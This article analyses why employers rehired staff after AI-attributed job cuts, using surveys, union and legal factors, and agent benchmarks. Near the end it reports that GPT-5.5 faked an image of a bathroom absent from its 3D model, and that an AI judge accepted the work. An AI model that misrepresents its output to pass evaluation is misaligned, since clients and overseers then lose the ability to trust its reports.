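Few workers can negotiate such terms alone. At Commonwealth Bank, the Finance Sector Union saved the 45 jobs before anyone had left, which is more than most of SHL's respondents asked for. But there is no report that the bank promised not to try replacing the workers again with an improved bot.

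Fujita and Moscarini found that, after layoffs in general, recall was much more common among union members, older workers and those in industries that produce goods. Many union contracts give laid-off members a right to return in order of seniority, which probably explains part of the difference for union members. But factories and building firms also use more temporary layoffs, so unions don't account for all of it. Customer service and office workers, whom AI-attributed cuts affect most, often have no union and no right to return.

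In much of Europe, employees also elect works councils, which employers must inform and consult about major changes. Stan reports that a revised European Union directive will make consultation before such job cuts an enforceable duty, with financial penalties for companies that ignore it. A company can still make the cuts after consulting the council, but the consultation could expose a poor plan early if the council asks how many calls the chatbot resolves and who will handle the rest.

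A council or union can also press the employer to move people to other jobs instead of dismissing them. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a survey by the staffing company Adecco and its outplacement business LHH, in which 73% of HR leaders whose organisations track rehiring costs said that firing and rehiring cost more than redeployment. LHH sells help with redeployment, and organisations that track these costs may be the ones that rehire most. More than half of the leaders who thought better redeployment would reduce layoffs said their organisation lacked the means to redeploy people effectively.

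## Will more capable AI undo the rehiring?

Nearly all the reported reversals involve AI that employers installed before mid-2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Employers will probably cut some of the restored roles again. The roles most likely to last are those where mistakes are expensive and someone has to check for them.

Klarna launched its chatbot in February 2024, a year and a half before OpenAI released GPT-5. Commonwealth Bank abandoned its planned cuts in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. Orgvue and Gartner ran their surveys that September and October, when the leading models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Careerminds ran its survey in February 2026 and asked about layoffs over the previous year. Robert Half had published its US result by June, the month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. SHL surveyed workers in June and July, but anyone who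 had already been replaced and asked back must have lost the job to an earlier system.

Many employers were also using older or simpler AI than the leading models, because a large company can take a year to choose and install new software. An employer that gave up on a chatbot in 2025 therefore knows little about what AI could do for the company in 2027.

### How far AI has moved

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, nearly all of which professionals had already completed. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the average price was $633.

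An agent receives the client's brief and the files that came with it. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so a good video missing its last minute fails.

In the first round of tests, the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed and was easy to judge. Some agents, for example, delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

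| Results published | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published the November result. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, compares it with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months, the number of projects the best agent passed rose from six to about 99. Results are similar on a different test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of 122 tasks.

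Some of the improvement on the index came from giving the agents more resources. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a limit of $30 per project in the early tests. By July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and work for 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work before it was submitted. Employers can do the same, so the higher scores are a fair guide to what they could now get from AI, though a less exact measure of how much the models themselves improved.

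### What a freelance project leaves out of a job

A freelancer's client has usually already decided what it wants, written it down and collected the files, which is often most of the work in an office. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, and Scale Labs lists customer service among the exclusions. The index therefore can't be used to test Gartner's February forecast about customer service. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies in that field report about themselves, such as Klarna's reports about its assistant.

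Hinchcliffe warns that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried the model before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course into a website. He thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless and the next was childish. Mollick had to point out both problems, though the AI fixed each within minutes. A company with such a system would need far fewer people to build websites, but it would still need someone to notice problems like these.

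The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked them by the standards it applies to people. The best models scored 65% on average, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October. A month later, Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

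A score of 65% means the models met about two-thirds of the requirements, not that they finished two-thirds of the tasks. The difference is clear in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which sets 50 professional tax assignments and requires 95% of the marks for a pass. Agents must also spot problems the client may have missed. The strongest model passed on 10.8% of its attempts.

### Why the rehiring may be temporary

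If an employer restored a role because the AI made too many mistakes, a better model may make the role unnecessary again. The same is true if productivity gains were smaller than expected, as some managers told Robert Half. But a company that needed more staff because orders grew, or because its teams never adopted the software, won't necessarily cut those jobs again when the software improves.

AI is also getting cheaper for a given quality of work. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models cost 20% less per token than the previous ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they also produce output up to 30% faster.

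A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task, though. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token but averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting, for nearly the same score. Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 at its own maximum. A company that decided in 2025 that AI was too expensive might reach the opposite conclusion now, or might choose the wrong setting and reach the same one again.

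Employers are still cutting jobs. At the end of October 2026, Bussewitz named Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among the latest companies to announce AI-related job cuts. She wrote that companies making such cuts considered some of the jobs redundant and shed others to free up money for AI, but she did not say which reasons applied to these three.

Jobs that are redundant because software does the work become less likely to return as models improve. Jobs cut to pay for AI may not return either, since a company that finds better models more useful may want to spend even more on AI.

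Better AI could also lead to more reversals for a while. Employers have to reverse cuts when AI delivers less than they expected, and expectations can rise faster than results. In McKinsey's surveys, more employers expected AI cuts in 2026 than in 2025, even though the 2025 forecasts had proved far too high. A manager who reads that AI now successfully completes 41.3% of freelance projects may lay off people whose work is very different from those projects.

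### What customers want and what the law requires

Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that angry customers want to be heard and "really want a human on the other end of the line". That is plausible, although SHL has a commercial interest in human hiring because it sells tests for choosing employees. Even so, the preference may not support many jobs. In 2024, Klarna's customers rated its chatbot about as highly as its human staff. The comparison probably favored the chatbot, because people handled the harder cases, but it suggests that many customers with a simple question don't mind who answers. Klarna's chief executive has since described human help as a "VIP service", which a company can provide with a small team.

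Legal duties to provide a human are firmer because they still apply when chatbots improve. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, people can generally ask for a human to step in when software alone has refused them a loan. The rule covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it wouldn't help someone asking about a late parcel. A general right to speak to a person, which Gartner had in mind in its January prediction, would cover many more cases.

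A right to speak to a person still doesn't set how many people a company must employ. Suppose 30% of customers insist on a person in 2027. If the chatbot improves and only 10% insist in 2029, the company needs about a third as many service workers to comply with the same law. The law guarantees that some human service survives, as Gartner expects it to at every Fortune 500 company, but companies could still cut most of the jobs.

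### Who answers for mistakes

When a tax return is wrong or a design is unsafe, a client or regulator wants a person or company to answer for it, because software can't pay a fine or lose a professional licence. Some of the Canadian managers in Robert Half's survey have already restored roles because of risk or compliance concerns.

Requiring a person to be accountable for a tax return protects the job of the accountant who signs it more than the jobs of the people who used to prepare it. An accountant who has to correct most of the AI's returns can sign only a few each day. If a model passed 90% of Surge AI's assignments instead of 10.8%, the same accountant could sign many more, and the firm would need fewer accountants to sign the same number of returns.

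### Whether demand will grow

If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employers need more people. Some evidence of this comes from freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But those projects are only part of the market, and both companies benefit from good news about AI and freelancing.

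Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rates became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper workers.

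Both findings can be true, because clients may be spending more on projects that involve AI while buying less of the work AI does well. Higher demand for chatbot developers does not help a dismissed translator. The 7% fall is small given that ChatGPT had been available for three years, but the data end before Fable 5 was released. The shift to cheaper workers also fits Forrester's expectation that restored jobs will pay less, although this evidence comes from freelancers rather than employees.

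### Whether checking gets cheaper

The strongest reason to expect some restored roles to last is that AI's work has to be checked, and the cost of checking doesn't fall in proportion to the number of mistakes. The technology analysis firm Signal65 found that Claude Fable 5.1 failed 7 of every 100 multi-step workflows, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14. A company that gave Fable 5.1 10,000 single jobs a month would still have about 140 failures. Because nobody knows in advance which jobs will fail, the company would have to check all 10,000 to find every failure.

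If each check costs $1, the company pays $10,000 a month, or about $71 for every failure it finds. With an older model that failed twice as often, the same checks would have cost about $36 per failure. As AI improves, finding each mistake costs more, and at some point the company saves money by letting the least costly mistakes through. A shop might stop checking chatbot answers about opening hours, where a mistake costs it little, but a hospital would still check doses. Better models would therefore end much of the oversight of routine work but leave most oversight in place where a single error can cost thousands.

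The size of the task also matters, because checking a large project can take far less time than doing it. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken professionals 28.9 hours. If an employer had Fable 5.2 attempt all 240 projects, checked each one and had people redo the failures from scratch, it would need about 60% of the original human hours, compared with about 98% using the best agent of October 2025. This assumes the failed projects were of average length, which is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found in July that agents did no worse on longer projects.

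The evaluators had a finished professional version for comparison, which an employer wouldn't have. But even two hours of checking per project would add only about 7% to the original hours. Checking is a much larger share of the work when the task is short. Reading through a three-minute customer chat and looking up the account may take as long as answering the customer would have.

Companies could try to automate the checking as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file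 to catch this. Newer models are better at using 3D software, so a judge built on Fable 5.2 might do much better. An employer would still need people to test the judge whenever its underlying model changed.

### How a forecast can come true before the jobs go again

Gartner's February forecast covers whether companies will rehire by 2027, but not how long the new staff will stay. A company could rehire by then, as Gartner predicts, and later cut enough jobs to leave it with fewer service workers than it had after its first round of cuts.

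| Year | What the company does | Service workers at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Has no chatbot | 100 |
| 2025 | Installs a chatbot and cuts 60 jobs | 40 |
| 2027 | Restores 20 jobs under a new title | 60 |
| 2029 | Installs a better chatbot and cuts 25 jobs | 35 |

A company that rehires by 2027 counts towards Gartner's 50% even if it cuts those jobs again in 2029. Gartner's later forecast for 2029 also doesn't show whether rehiring will last, because an employee can be rehired and dismissed again before the deadline.

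How employers bring work back will affect how easily they can cut it again. A company that hired permanent staff has to lay them off or wait for them to leave. One that uses a foreign contractor can let the contract expire, and one that uses on-demand workers, as Klarna has tested, can offer fewer hours. Neither of these has to announce a layoff, so Challenger might never count the second cut.
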